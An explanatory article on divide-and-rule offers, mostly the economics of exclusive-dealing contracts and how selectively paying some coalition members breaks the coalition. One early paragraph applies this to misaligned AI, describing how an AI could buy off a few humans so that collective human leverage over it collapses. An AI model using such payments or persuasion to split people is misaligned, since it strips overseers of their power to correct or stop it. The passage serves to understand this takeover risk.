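# Divide-and-rule offers: breaking a coalition by paying a few of its members

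## What a divide-and-rule offer is and why it can be cheap

A divide-and-rule offer is a payment to some members of a group, meant to keep the group from acting together. The payer would lose to a united group, and it saves money by leaving the unpaid members to bear their own losses. Economists mostly say "divide and conquer", after the Latin maxim *divide et impera*. In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) treat the maxim as a label for a family of related mechanisms, only one of which is paying people. They note that writers on law, history and politics invoke it often, and often loosely.

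Divide-and-rule offers appear in very different settings. A seller pays some customers not to deal with a new rival. A ruler robs one group and gives another a share of the proceeds. In *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, Spier and Che found the same pattern in lawsuits where going to court has fixed costs. In these cases, a single defendant can get many plaintiffs to settle for less than their claims are jointly worth, and the plaintiffs do worse the more of them there are.

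Divide-and-rule offers are of particular concern to people who study misaligned AI (AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend and would not accept), because an AI that could not yet prevail against united human opposition might not need to if it could induce enough humans to stand aside. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that without alignment humans stay as well off as they were before AI only while they have leverage, either because the AI depends on what they supply or because they can do it damage that is large relative to what it can produce. Most of that analysis treats humanity as one bargaining party. But when leverage works only if many people use it together, an AI could remove it by paying a few of them not to take part. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*,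 model a related danger in which people who face a common threat from AI fight among themselves, though their model involves infighting rather than payments.

### The situation

A dominant party, which may be a firm, a ruler or an AI, faces a coalition of N members who can stop it if enough of them hold out. Holding out might mean refusing a contract, joining a protest or keeping a machine switched off. Defecting means accepting the dominant party's terms and not resisting.

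The coalition can survive a few defections, but it fails once N* members have defected. Every member then loses x*, including those who never defected. The dominant party gains π per member, or N × π in total. In the cases of interest, x* is larger than π, so the members lose more than the dominant party gains. Monopoly is the standard example. The high price raises the seller's profit, but it also prevents purchases that would have been worth making, and nobody gets the value of those purchases.

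One more assumption matters for the arithmetic. A member who defects gives up her own x* for certain, because she has signed away her part of what the coalition protects. She loses it even if the others hold the line without her. (Plenty of real cases are not like this. A citizen who takes money to stay at home during an uprising still enjoys the result if the uprising succeeds. She is cheaper to buy, since she loses something only if her absence decides the outcome.)

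The sharp threshold is a simplification too. In *Contracts and externalities*, Genicot and Ray (2006) instead assume that a member's payoff from holding out rises with the number of others who have not signed a contract, so each defection can make refusal a little less attractive for the rest. A threshold combines these losses into a single drop, which is easier to follow.

### Ten members who each stand to lose 14

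Suppose a coalition has ten members and fails if six of them defect. If it fails, each member loses 14 and the dominant party gains 10 per member, or 100 in total. The figures 14 and 10 come from *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991), which uses them for a seller with a hundred customers. The dominant party makes all its offers at the same time, and every member can see them.

If the dominant party compensates all ten members at 14 each, it pays 140, which is more than the 100 it stands to gain, so it would do better to give up. If it pays only six of them, it spends 84 and keeps a profit of 16. Those six break even, because the payment equals their loss. The other four lose 14 each and receive nothing, so the members together are 56 worse off. Since the dominant party gains only 16, total wealth falls by 40.

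| Offer, if accepted | Cost | Dominant party's net result | Members' net result | Change in total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to each of the ten | 140 | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| 14 to six, nothing to four | 84 | +16 | −56 | −40 |
| 1 to each of the ten | 10 | +90 | −130 | −40 |

The last column is the same in every row because a side payment only moves money between the parties. The coalition's failure destroys the 40, since each of the ten members loses 4 more than the dominant party gains from her. The payments determine who bears this loss. The explanation of why anyone would accept the 1 in the bottom row comes below.

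Paying six members is profitable because N* × x*, the cost of compensating just enough members, is less than N × π, the whole gain. This holds whenever the share of members who must defect is smaller than π divided by x*, which is about 71 per cent here. Seven payments would cost 98 and leave a profit of 2, but eight would cost 112 and lose money.

Economists call the four members' loss an externality, meaning a loss that one person's choice imposes on others. Suppose five members have defected and the coalition still stands. A sixth accepts 14 and breaks even, but her defection costs the four remaining members 56 in total. Neither she nor the dominant party bears that loss, and without it the dominant party would make no profit. According to *Robust Exclusion Through Loyalty Discounts*, a paper on supplier contracts, the key to the whole line of models in which buyers accept deals that hurt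 buyers is that part of the loss from signing falls on a third party. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) generalizes the point to one party contracting with N others. When everyone can see the contracts, the waste arises because each deal changes what the other people would get by refusing theirs. In this example, the sixth defection lowers the value of refusing from 0 to −14 for each of the four.

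That sixth member was pivotal, meaning her choice decided whether the coalition held. A member is pivotal when exactly five of the others defect. With four or fewer other defectors the coalition survives whatever she does, and with six or more it fails whatever she does. When the dominant party signs up exactly six members, each is pivotal because any one of them could save the coalition by refusing, so they cost 14 apiece. A member who is sure that the coalition will fail anyway will defect for almost nothing, because she doesn't expect her refusal to save it.

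The offer in the middle row goes to only some members. If the dominant party had to give all ten the same terms, it could not compensate six and leave out four, and fully compensating all ten would cost too much. Equal terms would therefore prevent this kind of offer, but the bottom row of the table suggests that they would not make the coalition safe.

### Failing to coordinate and being outbid

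Game theorists predict behaviour by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player would gain by changing only her own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for the players, and they might not have picked it if they could have decided together. The same game can have several equilibria, some much worse for everyone than others.

The offer of 1 to each of the ten members has two equilibria. If a member expects the other nine to refuse, she refuses too, because accepting would gain her 1 and lose her 14. If she expects the other nine to accept, she expects to lose 14 whatever she does, because the coalition will break, so she accepts the 1. In the first equilibrium the coalition holds and nobody loses anything. In the second it breaks for a total payment of 10, and every member ends up 13 worse off. This is a coordination problem. Each member holds out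 only if she expects enough of the others to, so the outcome depends much more on what the members believe about one another than on the money.

The offer to six works differently, by outbidding the coalition. If the dominant party offers each of the six slightly more than 14, each does better by accepting, whatever the others do. A member who accepts gives up 14 if the coalition would have held and nothing if it would have failed, and she receives slightly more than 14 either way. The coalition therefore breaks even if its members have perfect confidence in each other.

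A test separates the two. Economists call an equilibrium coalition-proof if no group of members could improve on it by a joint change of plan that they would all keep to. Acceptance of 1 by all ten fails the test, since the ten could agree to refuse and each would then want to honour the agreement. Acceptance by the six passes, because they would gain nothing by a pact to refuse. (The model assumes that members care only about their own payoffs. With a premium of a coin or two over 14, a small amount of loyalty to the other four would upset it.)

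Communication helps against a coordination failure. Rasmusen and colleagues concede that the scheme they describe for shutting out a rival is unlikely to work where customers can easily talk to each other, but add that a seller might prevent such talk with sudden, short-lived offers. Talk alone does little against a dominant party that can afford to outbid the coalition, but money might do more. The four unpaid members stand to lose 56 between them, and they need to win back only one of the six paid members, who would give up just the small premium above 14. The four may not be able to find her and strike a deal she trusts, or do both before the dominant party raises its bid.

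Which danger a coalition faces depends heavily on N*. If the example required nine defections instead of six, fully compensating nine members would cost 126, more than the dominant party's gain of 100. The dominant party could not profitably outbid the coalition, so only the members' doubts about each other could break it.

Later theorists have kept the two apart. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, treats them as separate powers of the contracting party, one to steer people towards the equilibrium it prefers and one to offer different people different terms, and examines what happens when a rule forbids either. Genicot and Ray assume there is no coordination failure and study what an unwelcome contracting party would still offer. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, works out how to make acceptance certain. The contracting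 party ranks the members, pays the first enough that she will accept whatever the others do, pays the second enough that she will accept given that the first does, and so on down the list. Chan proves that in a wide class of models such a scheme, with the right order, is the best available to a party that is pessimistic enough about which equilibrium it will get. For ten identical members, the scheme gives 14 to each of the first six and nothing to the rest, since by the seventh the coalition has already failed. The party in the example must therefore pay 84 to be certain of success, and if it pays less, the outcome depends on what the members expect of each other.

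These results depend on members being able to see one another's offers. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium when offers are public, but not when they are private, provided that a member who receives a surprising offer still believes everybody else received the expected one. The example suggests why. Suppose all ten members expect that six of them will get 14. The dominant party could secretly skip one of the six and instead approach one of the other four, who thinks the coalition is lost and will sign for almost nothing. That saves almost 14, so the dominant party would not stick to the expected pattern. Even with private offers, though, all ten can still end up signing for very little if each expects the rest to sign.

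### Buy-outs, threats and persuasion

A fair buy-out compensates the whole group. In the example, this would cost 140, so the buy-out would go ahead only if the dominant party gained at least that much. If π were 16, the gain would be 160, so the dominant party could pay all ten members in full and keep 20, leaving nobody worse off. A buy-out of everyone therefore happens only when the change creates more than it destroys. Selective payment removes that safeguard. A member can't tell from her own contract whether the others are also being paid, because either way she gets 14 for a loss of 14.

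A dominant party can also break a coalition with threats. Posner and colleagues list penalties alongside bribes and the sabotage of communication channels. A penalty makes holding out worse instead of making defecting better. If the dominant party could credibly threaten six members with a fine of slightly more than 14 for holding out, they would defect just as surely as if it had paid them. Unlike an offer, which costs money when it succeeds, a threat costs money mainly when it fails and the dominant party has to carry it out. The members would also lose the full 140 between them instead of 56. The distinction between offers and threats is less clear in a coordination failure, because a member who accepts an offer of 1 for fear that the other nine will sign is 13 worse off than if nobody had approached her.

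Persuasion changes members' beliefs without changing their payoffs. The dominant party might convince members that they would lose little if the coalition failed, leaving little to compensate. Or it might convince each member that the others have already given up, causing the coordination failure without paying anyone. Payment and persuasion can also work together. If everyone can see a few well-paid members defect, the rest have evidence that the coalition is collapsing, and the dominant party may not have to pay all six in full.

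## The exclusive-dealing model: paying some buyers to shut out a rival

Economists developed much of the theory of divide-and-rule offers while arguing about exclusive contracts, in which a buyer promises not to buy from a seller's competitors. The dominant party is an incumbent, a firm that already controls a market, and the coalition is its customers. If enough customers stay free to buy from a potential rival, the rival enters the market and prices fall. Otherwise it stays out, and everyone keeps paying the monopoly price.

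### The Chicago objection

Judges had condemned several contracts of this kind, but scholars of the Chicago School, who were sceptical of much antitrust law, doubted that an incumbent could profit from them. As Rasmusen and colleagues recount, Aaron Director and Edward Levi began this criticism in 1956. Richard Posner and Robert Bork continued it in the 1970s and concluded that courts should ignore apparently exclusionary contracts. They argued that a buyer who signs gives up the lower price that competition would bring, so the incumbent has to pay her at least as much as she loses. But she loses more than the incumbent gains, so the incumbent can't profit by paying her enough to sign.

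Suppose again that each buyer loses 14 (x*) and the incumbent gains 10 from each (π). The difference of 4 is the deadweight loss, the value lost because the monopoly price prevents some purchases. If the incumbent pays each buyer 14 to sign, it loses 4 on every contract.

This is correct when every buyer is pivotal. To show why, Rasmusen and colleagues first suppose that the rival can produce as cheaply for one customer as for a hundred. It would then enter to serve even one buyer who hasn't signed, so any buyer could get the competitive price by refusing to sign, whatever the others did. She won't take less than 14 and the incumbent won't pay more than 10, so nobody signs.

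*Exclusive Contracts with Cournot Competition* (Johansen and Shaffer, 2020) points out that the Chicago argument also depends on how fiercely the two firms would compete after entry. The argument assumes that competition would push the price down to the incumbent's cost, leaving the incumbent with no profit. If competition is milder, the incumbent would still earn a margin after entry but would sell fewer units. Shutting out the rival then lets it charge a higher price and also earn that margin on extra sales. Because those sales come at the rival's expense, the incumbent can use the profit from them to help pay the buyer.

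This can make exclusion profitable even with a single buyer. Johansen and Shaffer start from a formula by Joseph Farrell for two firms that choose how much to produce and face a straight-line demand curve. If nobody would pay more than 100 for the product and the incumbent's cost is 60 per unit, the formula implies that the incumbent and the buyer jointly lose from entry whenever the rival's cost is between 40 and 60, so both would gain from a contract that kept out a cheaper producer. They gain because neither counts the rival's lost profit, not because one buyer exploits another.

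### A rival that needs enough customers

Rasmusen and colleagues kept the fierce competition but changed the rival's costs. In their main model a firm must reach a minimum efficient scale, the smallest output at which its average cost is as low as it can get. They keep this scale modest, so that two firms can serve the whole market as cheaply as one. Events then run in this order:

1. The incumbent sells to everyone during a first period and offers a bonus to any customer who signs an exclusive contract.
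2. All the customers decide at the same time whether to sign.
3. The rival sees how many have signed and decides whether to enter.
4. In a second period, the incumbent charges the monopoly price to those who signed. The others pay a price equal to cost if the rival has entered, and the monopoly price if it hasn't.

N* is the smallest number of signatures that leaves the rival with too few customers to cover its costs. Rasmusen and colleagues give the example of a market with 100 customers and a rival that must serve 15, where 86 signatures keep it out because only 14 customers remain. (The count depends on how the free customers divide themselves. The formal model has them split evenly between sellers who charge the same price. A rival that needed 15 customers would then need 30 free ones, and 71 signatures would be enough.)

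Now no single customer can bring the rival in, so a small bonus leads to the same two equilibria as the offer of 1 to each of ten members. Either everyone signs or nobody does. In the "all sign" equilibrium the bonus can be zero, because a customer who thinks exclusion is certain loses nothing by signing. Rasmusen and colleagues also found equilibria in which the customers in effect randomize, and exclusion succeeds with a probability between 0 and 1 that is higher when x* is smaller.

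The argument does not require the excluding firm to be a monopolist already. A newcomer could in principle use the same contracts to drive out established sellers, though Rasmusen and colleagues expect most readers to find this less plausible. An incumbent has an advantage when customers cannot confer and must guess what the others will do, because staying with the familiar seller is an obvious choice. The incumbent also knows who its customers are, whereas a newcomer would have to find them.

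A customer who receives an offer might also infer that the incumbent expects the others to sign, since the incumbent gains nothing from an offer that fails. This inference is weak if making offers costs nothing, because the incumbent would then have little reason to hold back even when it expected to fail.

Rasmusen and colleagues made one further claim, the one that later needed repair. They argued that "all sign" is the only equilibrium if the incumbent's total gain, N × π, exceeds N* × x*, the cost of fully compensating just enough customers to exclude the rival. They reasoned that every customer knows the incumbent could always buy N* customers at full price, and so expects exclusion to succeed and signs for nothing.

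### Uniform and selective offers

In *Naked Exclusion: Comment*, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston (2000) corrected the analysis by separating two kinds of offer that Rasmusen and colleagues had treated as one. The original model has one bonus, open to every customer who signs, but the proof has the incumbent paying x* to N* customers and nothing to the rest. An incumbent limited to a uniform bonus can't do that. If it offers 14 to anyone who signs, all 100 customers sign, and it pays 1,400 for a gain of 1,000.

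Under uniform offers, the incumbent never profits from a bonus large enough to compensate anyone. It has to offer less than 10, and buyers accept that only because they expect the others to sign. Exclusion by a uniform offer is therefore not coalition-proof, and buyers who can coordinate will defeat it. This is true however small N* is, as long as the buyers are identical.

Selective offers change the result. As in the ten-member example, the incumbent can pay N* buyers in full and leave out the others, and it profits whenever

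N × π > N* × x*.

With 100 buyers, a π of 10 and an x* of 14, the left side is 1,000. The incumbent can afford to pay the full x* to at most 71 buyers, for a total of 994, since 72 would cost 1,008.

| Signatures needed (N*) | Cost at 14 each | Incumbent's net result | If buyers can coordinate | If they can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 840 | +160 | Rival stays out | Rival stays out |
| 71 | 994 | +6 | Rival stays out | Rival stays out |
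| 72 | 1,008 | −8 | Rival enters | Either outcome |
| 90 | 1,260 | −260 | Rival enters | Either outcome |

Coordination doesn't protect the buyers in the top two rows, because the incumbent can outbid them. With a straight-line demand curve and constant costs, a monopolist's profit is always two thirds of what its buyers lose, so it can outbid perfectly coordinated buyers whenever it needs fewer than two thirds of them.

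Coordination still affects the price. If the buyers expect the worst of one another, an incumbent that needs 60 of them might pay anything from nothing to 840 in total. If they coordinate well, it has to pay the full 840. Sixty buyers who can act together have no reason to accept nothing, since they could refuse and bring the rival in. Rasmusen and colleagues had nevertheless settled on a price of zero, arguing that buyers who know they can be outbid will give in at once.

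In their published reply, Rasmusen and colleagues thanked Segal and Whinston for improving the analysis and restated two conditions for naked exclusion to work. First, there must be a minimum efficient scale. Second, the victims must expect the tactic to succeed and be unable to coordinate to defeat it. The second condition fits uniform offers well. It is too strict for selective offers if coordination means only agreeing to refuse, because the incumbent can succeed even against buyers who have agreed to do so. It makes more sense if coordination also lets buyers who are left out pay one of the others to refuse.

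### The term missing from the Chicago argument

Segal and Whinston close with a formula that locates the mistake in the Chicago argument. Measure everything against the world in which the rival enters, and suppose the incumbent leaves each buyer with exactly what she would get by refusing. Then

incumbent's profit = change in the joint wealth of the incumbent and the buyers − total of what the buyers would each get by refusing.

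If the incumbent needs 60 signatures and buys exactly 60, it gains 1,000 and the buyers lose 1,400 before any payments, so the joint wealth of the incumbent and the buyers falls by 400. Each of the 60 paid buyers is pivotal. If she refused, the rival would enter and she would lose nothing, so refusing is worth 0 to her. Each of the other 40 loses 14 whether or not she signs, so refusing is worth −14 to her and −560 to the 40 together. The incumbent's profit is the change in joint wealth minus the total value of refusing for all the buyers, or −400 − (−560) = 160.

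The Chicago argument in effect treats every buyer's refusal as worth 0, which would leave the incumbent with a loss of 400. That overlooks how the contracts other people sign reduce what a buyer can get by refusing. In symbols, the incumbent's profit from a selective offer is

N × π − N* × x* = N × (π − x*) + (N − N*) × x*.

The first term on the right is the triangle loss, which is always negative here. The second is the loss to the buyers who are left out. Exclusion is profitable when the second term outweighs the first.

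The same formula applies when buyers fail to coordinate. If all 100 buyers sign for nothing because each expects the rest to, each refusal is worth −14, for a total of −1,400. The incumbent then keeps the whole 1,000 (−400 + 1,400).

Milder competition after entry can make exclusion easier or harder, depending on which of two effects is stronger. Johansen and Shaffer found that the incumbent could afford to sign a larger share of the buyers, because it loses less on each contract. But a rival that earns more from each customer may survive with fewer of them, so the incumbent might also need more signatures.

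### Buyers of different sizes

Real buyers differ in size, and this affects whom the incumbent pays. Chen and Zápal (2022), in *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers*, give each buyer a size and make her loss and the incumbent's profit from her proportional to it. Exclusion then depends on the combined size of the buyers who sign.

Suppose three buyers have sizes 1, 1 and 1.5, and the incumbent must sign up a combined size of at least 1.5. Using the figures of 14 and 10 per unit of size, it could pay the two small buyers 28 in total or the larger one 21, so it pays the larger one. The cheapest group is the one with the smallest combined size that meets the threshold. If the incumbent instead needs a certain number of buyers, whatever their sizes, it pays the smallest ones.

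Some buyers are so large that the rival would enter to serve one of them alone. Chen and Zápal call these veto buyers, since exclusion can't happen unless they sign. Under simultaneous selective offers, a veto buyer always gets full compensation if the incumbent excludes the rival, but her presence doesn't necessarily protect the other buyers. With three buyers of sizes 1, 1 and 3 and a threshold of 3, the incumbent can pay the large buyer 42, pay the two small buyers nothing, and collect a monopoly profit of 50.

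A uniform offer also protects buyers less when they differ in size. Consider four buyers of sizes 1, 1, 1 and 3, with a threshold of 3. An incumbent that has to offer everyone the same sum can offer 14, which fully compensates the three small buyers. Once they sign, the rival stays out. The large buyer loses 42 but can no longer prevent it, so she takes the 14 too. The incumbent pays 56 and gains 60, and the buyers could not have stopped it by coordinating. A rule requiring payments in proportion to size would restore the protection, because the incumbent would then have to pay 84, more than it gains.

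### When buyers can't see each other's offers

*Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2016) finds that paying some buyers in full and leaving out the rest fails if each buyer sees only her own offer. This result holds under the two assumptions about buyers' beliefs that economists most often use in this field. Segal and Whinston, who analysed offers that every buyer can see, had thought that secrecy would change little.

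The assumptions concern what a buyer thinks when she gets an offer she didn't expect. A buyer with passive beliefs assumes that everyone else still got the offer she had expected them to get. This belief let the dominant party in the ten-member example secretly replace a paid member with an unpaid one for almost nothing. If 60 of 100 buyers are due to get 14 each and the other 40 nothing, the incumbent can replace 40 of the paid buyers with the 40 unpaid ones in the same way, and its costs fall from 840 to slightly more than 280.

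A buyer with passive beliefs is a little naive, since the incumbent would adjust its other offers to suit the surprising one. A buyer with wary beliefs assumes that the incumbent has made everyone else the most profitable offers it could, given the offer she received. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2015), in slides on an earlier version of the work with the same title, prove by contradiction that selective exclusion fails with wary beliefs too.

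If the selective plan is an equilibrium, buyers must be refusing everything below 14, because otherwise the incumbent would have offered less. Suppose one of the 40 unpaid buyers then receives a surprise offer of 5. She reasons that the incumbent knows she refuses such offers, so it must have arranged to get its 60 signatures elsewhere. The rival will therefore stay out whatever she does, and she should take the 5. This contradicts her refusing everything below 14, so the selective plan is not an equilibrium.

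The plan would work if buyers held other beliefs. A buyer might assume that everyone received the same surprising offer, or that the incumbent was counting on her signature and had bought only 59 others' signatures. In either case she could think that her refusal would matter, so she would hold out for 14. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer consider such beliefs unrealistic because they require the buyer to think that the incumbent either made its other offers badly or misjudged what she would accept.

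The disagreement with Segal and Whinston is smaller than it looks, because the two results concern different things. An incumbent that secretly offers 60 buyers slightly more than 14 will still get 60 signatures, since each buyer gains by signing whatever she believes about the rest. So when 60 signatures are affordable, "nobody signs" can't be an equilibrium, even if offers are secret. But with secret offers, buyers can't trust the incumbent to pay 60 of them in full when it could replace many of them more cheaply. In the remaining equilibria, more buyers sign than necessary and all of them sign for nothing. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer show that these equilibria exist whatever buyers believe about unexpected offers.

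If the offers are secret, the buyers may therefore lose their compensation while the rival still stays out. Secrecy could help them if they can also coordinate, because they could defeat offers that pay nothing by refusing them together. The incumbent would then want to pay 60 buyers in full, but once it planned to do so, it would want to cheat by offering less, so the model seems to have no stable outcome in which the players don't randomize. This protects the buyers somewhat, but far from completely.

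An incumbent can also try to make its promises visible. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer suggest that it might make a binding public announcement, or publish rules that entitle buyers to payment if they meet a quantity or loyalty target. It could still make secret side offers to others, but it would find it hard to withhold payment from buyers who had met the published conditions. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer later extended the result for passive beliefs to technology adoption, labour relations and the settlement of lawsuits.

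### Rivals who can make their own offers

The rival in these models does nothing until the buyers have signed. According to *Exclusive contracts and demand foreclosure* (Spector, 2007), this fits poorly with most of the relevant case law, where the firm complaining of exclusion was already in the market and could have made counter-offers. If everyone affected could bargain freely and sign contracts of any complexity, they would agree on the outcome that created the most wealth and divide the gains. The rival and the unpaid buyers would together outbid the incumbent.

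In *Strategic Buyers and Exclusionary Contracts* (1994), Innes and Sexton model buyers who can sign contracts with the rival or produce the good themselves. Exclusive contracts in this model usually do no harm and keep out only rivals whose entry would be wasteful. But when there are many unorganized buyers, the incumbent uses divide-and-conquer contracts, which sometimes keep out an efficient rival. Innes and Sexton propose banning price discrimination but otherwise allowing exclusive contracts. This remedy is milder than banning the contracts and directly targets selective offers. It relies on buyers having alternatives to the incumbent, since a uniform offer can still shut out a rival when buyers fail to coordinate.

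Spector allowed both firms to bid at the start. His model has two firms and two identical buyers, and one firm loses money unless it serves both buyers. An equilibrium without exclusion always exists. If the firms can make simple selective offers, one with exclusion may also exist, even though the buyers can coordinate. Exclusion disappears if a rule forbids discrimination, or if the contracts can let a buyer leave for a fixed penalty. The penalty prevents exclusion because another party can pay it to free the buyer.

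A rival's presence generally makes exclusion much harder, but Spector found that it makes no difference under the special assumptions of Rasmusen and colleagues. A likely reason is that the rival in their model can't afford to bid for buyers. Competition would drive its price down to its cost, so the buyers would get all the benefits of its entry and it would have no profit to fund a bid.

*Exclusionary Pricing When Scale Matters*, by Karlinger and Motta, models a rival that can bid for buyers. The rival has lower production costs than the incumbent, and both firms can charge each buyer a different price. They sell a network good, which is useful only if enough people use the same version. The incumbent already has enough users, while the rival still has to attract them. Both firms announce their prices publicly and at the same time, so the incumbent can't lock in buyers before the rival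 arrives.

In a small example, two equal buyers each value the good at 10, the incumbent's cost is 8 per unit, and the rival needs both buyers. If each firm must charge everyone the same price, the rival can win both buyers with a price of 8, however small its cost advantage. If prices can differ between buyers, the incumbent can respond by selling to one for just under 8 and charging the other 10. The first buyer leaves the rival, whose product then becomes useless, so the second buyer has to pay the incumbent 10.

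To be safe, the rival must charge each buyer so little that the incumbent can't afford to win either of them. The incumbent earns 2 from the buyer it overcharges, so it can lose up to 2 on the other. The rival must therefore sell to both at 6 or less. If its cost is 7, it can't enter, even though it could serve the market more cheaply than the incumbent. Both firms can price selectively, but this is worth more to the incumbent, which needs to win only one buyer while the rival has to keep both.

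Karlinger and Motta also found equilibria in which every buyer stays with the incumbent even though the rival charges less. These equilibria exist under any pricing rule, but none of them survives if the buyers can switch together.

Kitamura (2008), in *Exclusionary Vertical Contracts with Multiple Entrants*, finds that several potential entrants make exclusion harder, because they would compete with each other and so give a buyer more to gain by refusing an exclusive contract. But Kitamura, Matsushima and colleagues (2025), in *Naked Exclusion under Exclusive-offer Competition*, show that a supplier is willing to pay more for an exclusive contract when an established rival is also bidding for one. The supplier may lose all its business if its bid fails, whereas a supplier facing only a potential entrant is protecting its monopoly profit.

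### Buyers who compete with each other

In the model so far, one buyer's purchases do not affect another's business. That may be a reasonable assumption for households, but many buyers are firms that sell to the same customers. Motta and Fumagalli (2006), in *Exclusive dealing and entry, when buyers compete*, argue that strong competition among such buyers makes exclusion fail.

If nine of a town's ten shopkeepers have signed with the incumbent and the tenth buys from a cheaper rival instead, she can undercut the others and take many of their customers. She then orders far more than a tenth of the town's supply, which may be enough on its own to bring the rival in. If it is, each shopkeeper is pivotal again, as in the Chicago argument. To sign her, the incumbent also has to compensate her for the trade she would have taken from the others, and Motta and Fumagalli find that it can't afford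 to. Every shopkeeper can see this, so none signs.

Fumagalli and Motta, in *Buyers’ miscoordination, entry, and downstream competition*, found that exclusion through failed coordination is less likely with fewer buyers and disappears if they all purchase through a single agency. Fierce competition among the buyers also makes such exclusion less likely.

Wright (2009), in *Exclusive Dealing and Entry, When Buyers Compete*, disputed the claim that competition among buyers defeats exclusive contracts. He found errors in the original analysis of the case where suppliers charge a fixed fee plus a price per unit. With those errors corrected, exclusive contracts again shut out the rival if it needs a large enough scale or if its cost advantage isn't too big. The buyers, which are shops, have a reason to want the rival kept out, because cheap supplies would set off a price war among them and shrink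 the whole industry's profits. An exclusive contract prevents this, and the incumbent can share the monopoly profit with the shops that sign, at the expense of shoppers, who aren't party to the contracts.

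## Offers made one at a time, or payable only if they decide the outcome

In most of the models above, the dominant party makes all its offers at once. It can often pay less by making them publicly, one member at a time, because each member can then work out what the party will do if she refuses. It can also promise large sums payable only if a member's act decides the outcome, and then avoid paying them by ensuring that no single member's act is decisive.

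### Approaching members in turn

In the earlier example, a ten-member coalition fails after six defections, with losses of 14 and gains of 10 per member. The dominant party had to pay 84 to be certain of success when it made all its offers together. Suppose instead that it makes each member a single final offer, one member at a time, and lets everyone see who has accepted.

If the first member refuses, nine remain and the party needs six of them. It can still pay six members 84 for a gain of 100, so it will keep making offers. The same is true after a second, third and fourth refusal. The first member therefore can't save the coalition by refusing, and she accepts an offer of nothing, or of one coin if she would otherwise be indifferent. Everyone after her is in the same position or a weaker one, so the party's cost falls from 84 to zero.

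In that case the party could have afforded the full price anyway. The result is more surprising when it couldn't. Suppose the coalition fails only after nine defections. Nine full payments cost 126, so a party making simultaneous offers can't outbid the members. But if it has already paid the first seven members 14 each, that 98 is gone whatever happens next. The party also keeps the 10 it earns from each of those seven, since they have signed away their right to buy elsewhere. It still stands to gain 30 from the other three members and needs two of them, who would cost 28 at full price, so it will go on even if the eighth member refuses. She can see this, so she signs for nothing, and so does the ninth.

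The seventh member was in a stronger position. If she had refused, the party would have had to pay 42 for all three remaining members with only 40 left to gain, so it would have given up. That made her pivotal, and the party had to pay her the full 14, as it had paid each of the six before her. It spent 98 in total and made a profit of 2.

Each full payment lowers the remaining bill by 14 but the remaining gain by only 10, so the party has more reason to continue after each payment.

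| Defections needed, out of ten | Cost of outbidding the members all at once | Cost when approaching them in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84 | 0 |
| 7 | 98 | 0 |
| 8 | 112 (not worth paying) | 0 |
| 9 | 126 (not worth paying) | 98 |
| 10 | 140 (not worth paying) | 140 (not worth paying) |

### The general rule

Segal and Whinston worked out the rule for any number of members in their comment on naked exclusion. It starts with S0 = N*, and each later value comes from the one before:

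next S = (S × x* − N × π) / (x* − π), rounded up.

The number after the S is how many more members can refuse the party's offer without saving the coalition, so S1 applies when one more can. The value of S is the number of signatures the party must hold before the remaining members will sign for nothing. Until then, every member it approaches is pivotal and must be paid x*. If even one more refusal would save the coalition, this is true until N* members have signed, so the sequence starts at N*.

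The next value of S is the smallest whole number of signatures, s, with which the party would carry on after one more refusal. It would then have to buy S − s more at the full price, where S is the current value, and would still have N − s members to gain from. It therefore carries on if (N − s) × π is at least (S − s) × x*.

A party that needs N* of N members can initially tolerate N − N* refusals. The value of the sequence after that many steps is the number of members the party pays, at x* each. If the value is zero or less, it pays nobody. Exclusion occurs if the party can afford the total, which is equivalent to S reaching zero or below after one more step.

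With 100 buyers, of whom 94 must sign, the full price is 1,316 and the gain is 1,000. The sequence runs 94, 79, 27, and then below zero. If the party had one refusal to spare, it would have to pay 79 buyers 1,106, so it would never start. With two to spare, it would have to pay only 27 buyers, at a cost of 378. After that, everyone would know that it preferred buying another 52 signatures to giving up. With three to spare, the first buyer it approaches knows that her refusal would merely send it off to pay 27 others, so she signs for nothing. The party actually has six refusals to spare, and exclusion is free. (At 79 signatures it is exactly indifferent, with 210 to gain and 210 to pay. If it insisted on a strict gain, the sequence would run 94, 80, 31, and then below zero.)

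Rasmusen and colleagues analysed the same kind of sequence in 1991 but did not take the reasoning far enough. They saw that a party which has paid 70 of 100 buyers and needs 90 will clearly go on to secure the other 20, and that this lets it offer the earlier buyers nothing as well. But their condition for exclusion in effect allows for only one spare refusal, and with these figures it holds only if N* is below 92. They concluded that otherwise the first buyers could safely refuse, so at an N* of 94 they would have predicted that the rival enters. The full calculation shows that exclusion costs nothing up to an N* of 97, and that the buyers are safe only from 98.

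Rounding aside, the sequence has a simple pattern. The gap between N and S grows at every step by the factor x* / (x* − π), so that after k steps

N − S ≈ (N − N*) × (x* / (x* − π))^k.

Here the factor is 14/4, or 3.5, so the gap grows from 6 to 21, 73.5 and then about 257, which is more than the whole market. Because this growth is exponential, a large coalition has to be almost unanimous to survive. With a million members and the same losses and gains, the party doesn't need to pay anyone if it can succeed even when ten members refuse. The factor is much closer to 1 when members stand to lose far more than the party gains, which matters later for catastrophic losses.

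### Why many small members are cheaper than a few large ones

A corollary concerns the size of the members. Suppose the total loss is still 140 and the total gain still 100, the party needs 90 per cent of the market, and the number of buyers in that market varies.

With five buyers, each loses 28 and the party needs all five. That would cost 140, so it gives up. With ten buyers, it needs nine and succeeds at a cost of 98, as shown above. With twenty buyers, each loses 7 and the party needs eighteen. The sequence runs 18, 13, and then below zero, and since the party can tolerate two refusals, it succeeds without paying anything. The total money at stake is the same in all three markets, but the party can tolerate more refusals when the buyers are smaller. As long as it needs less than the whole market, dividing the same demand among ever smaller buyers eventually makes exclusion free.

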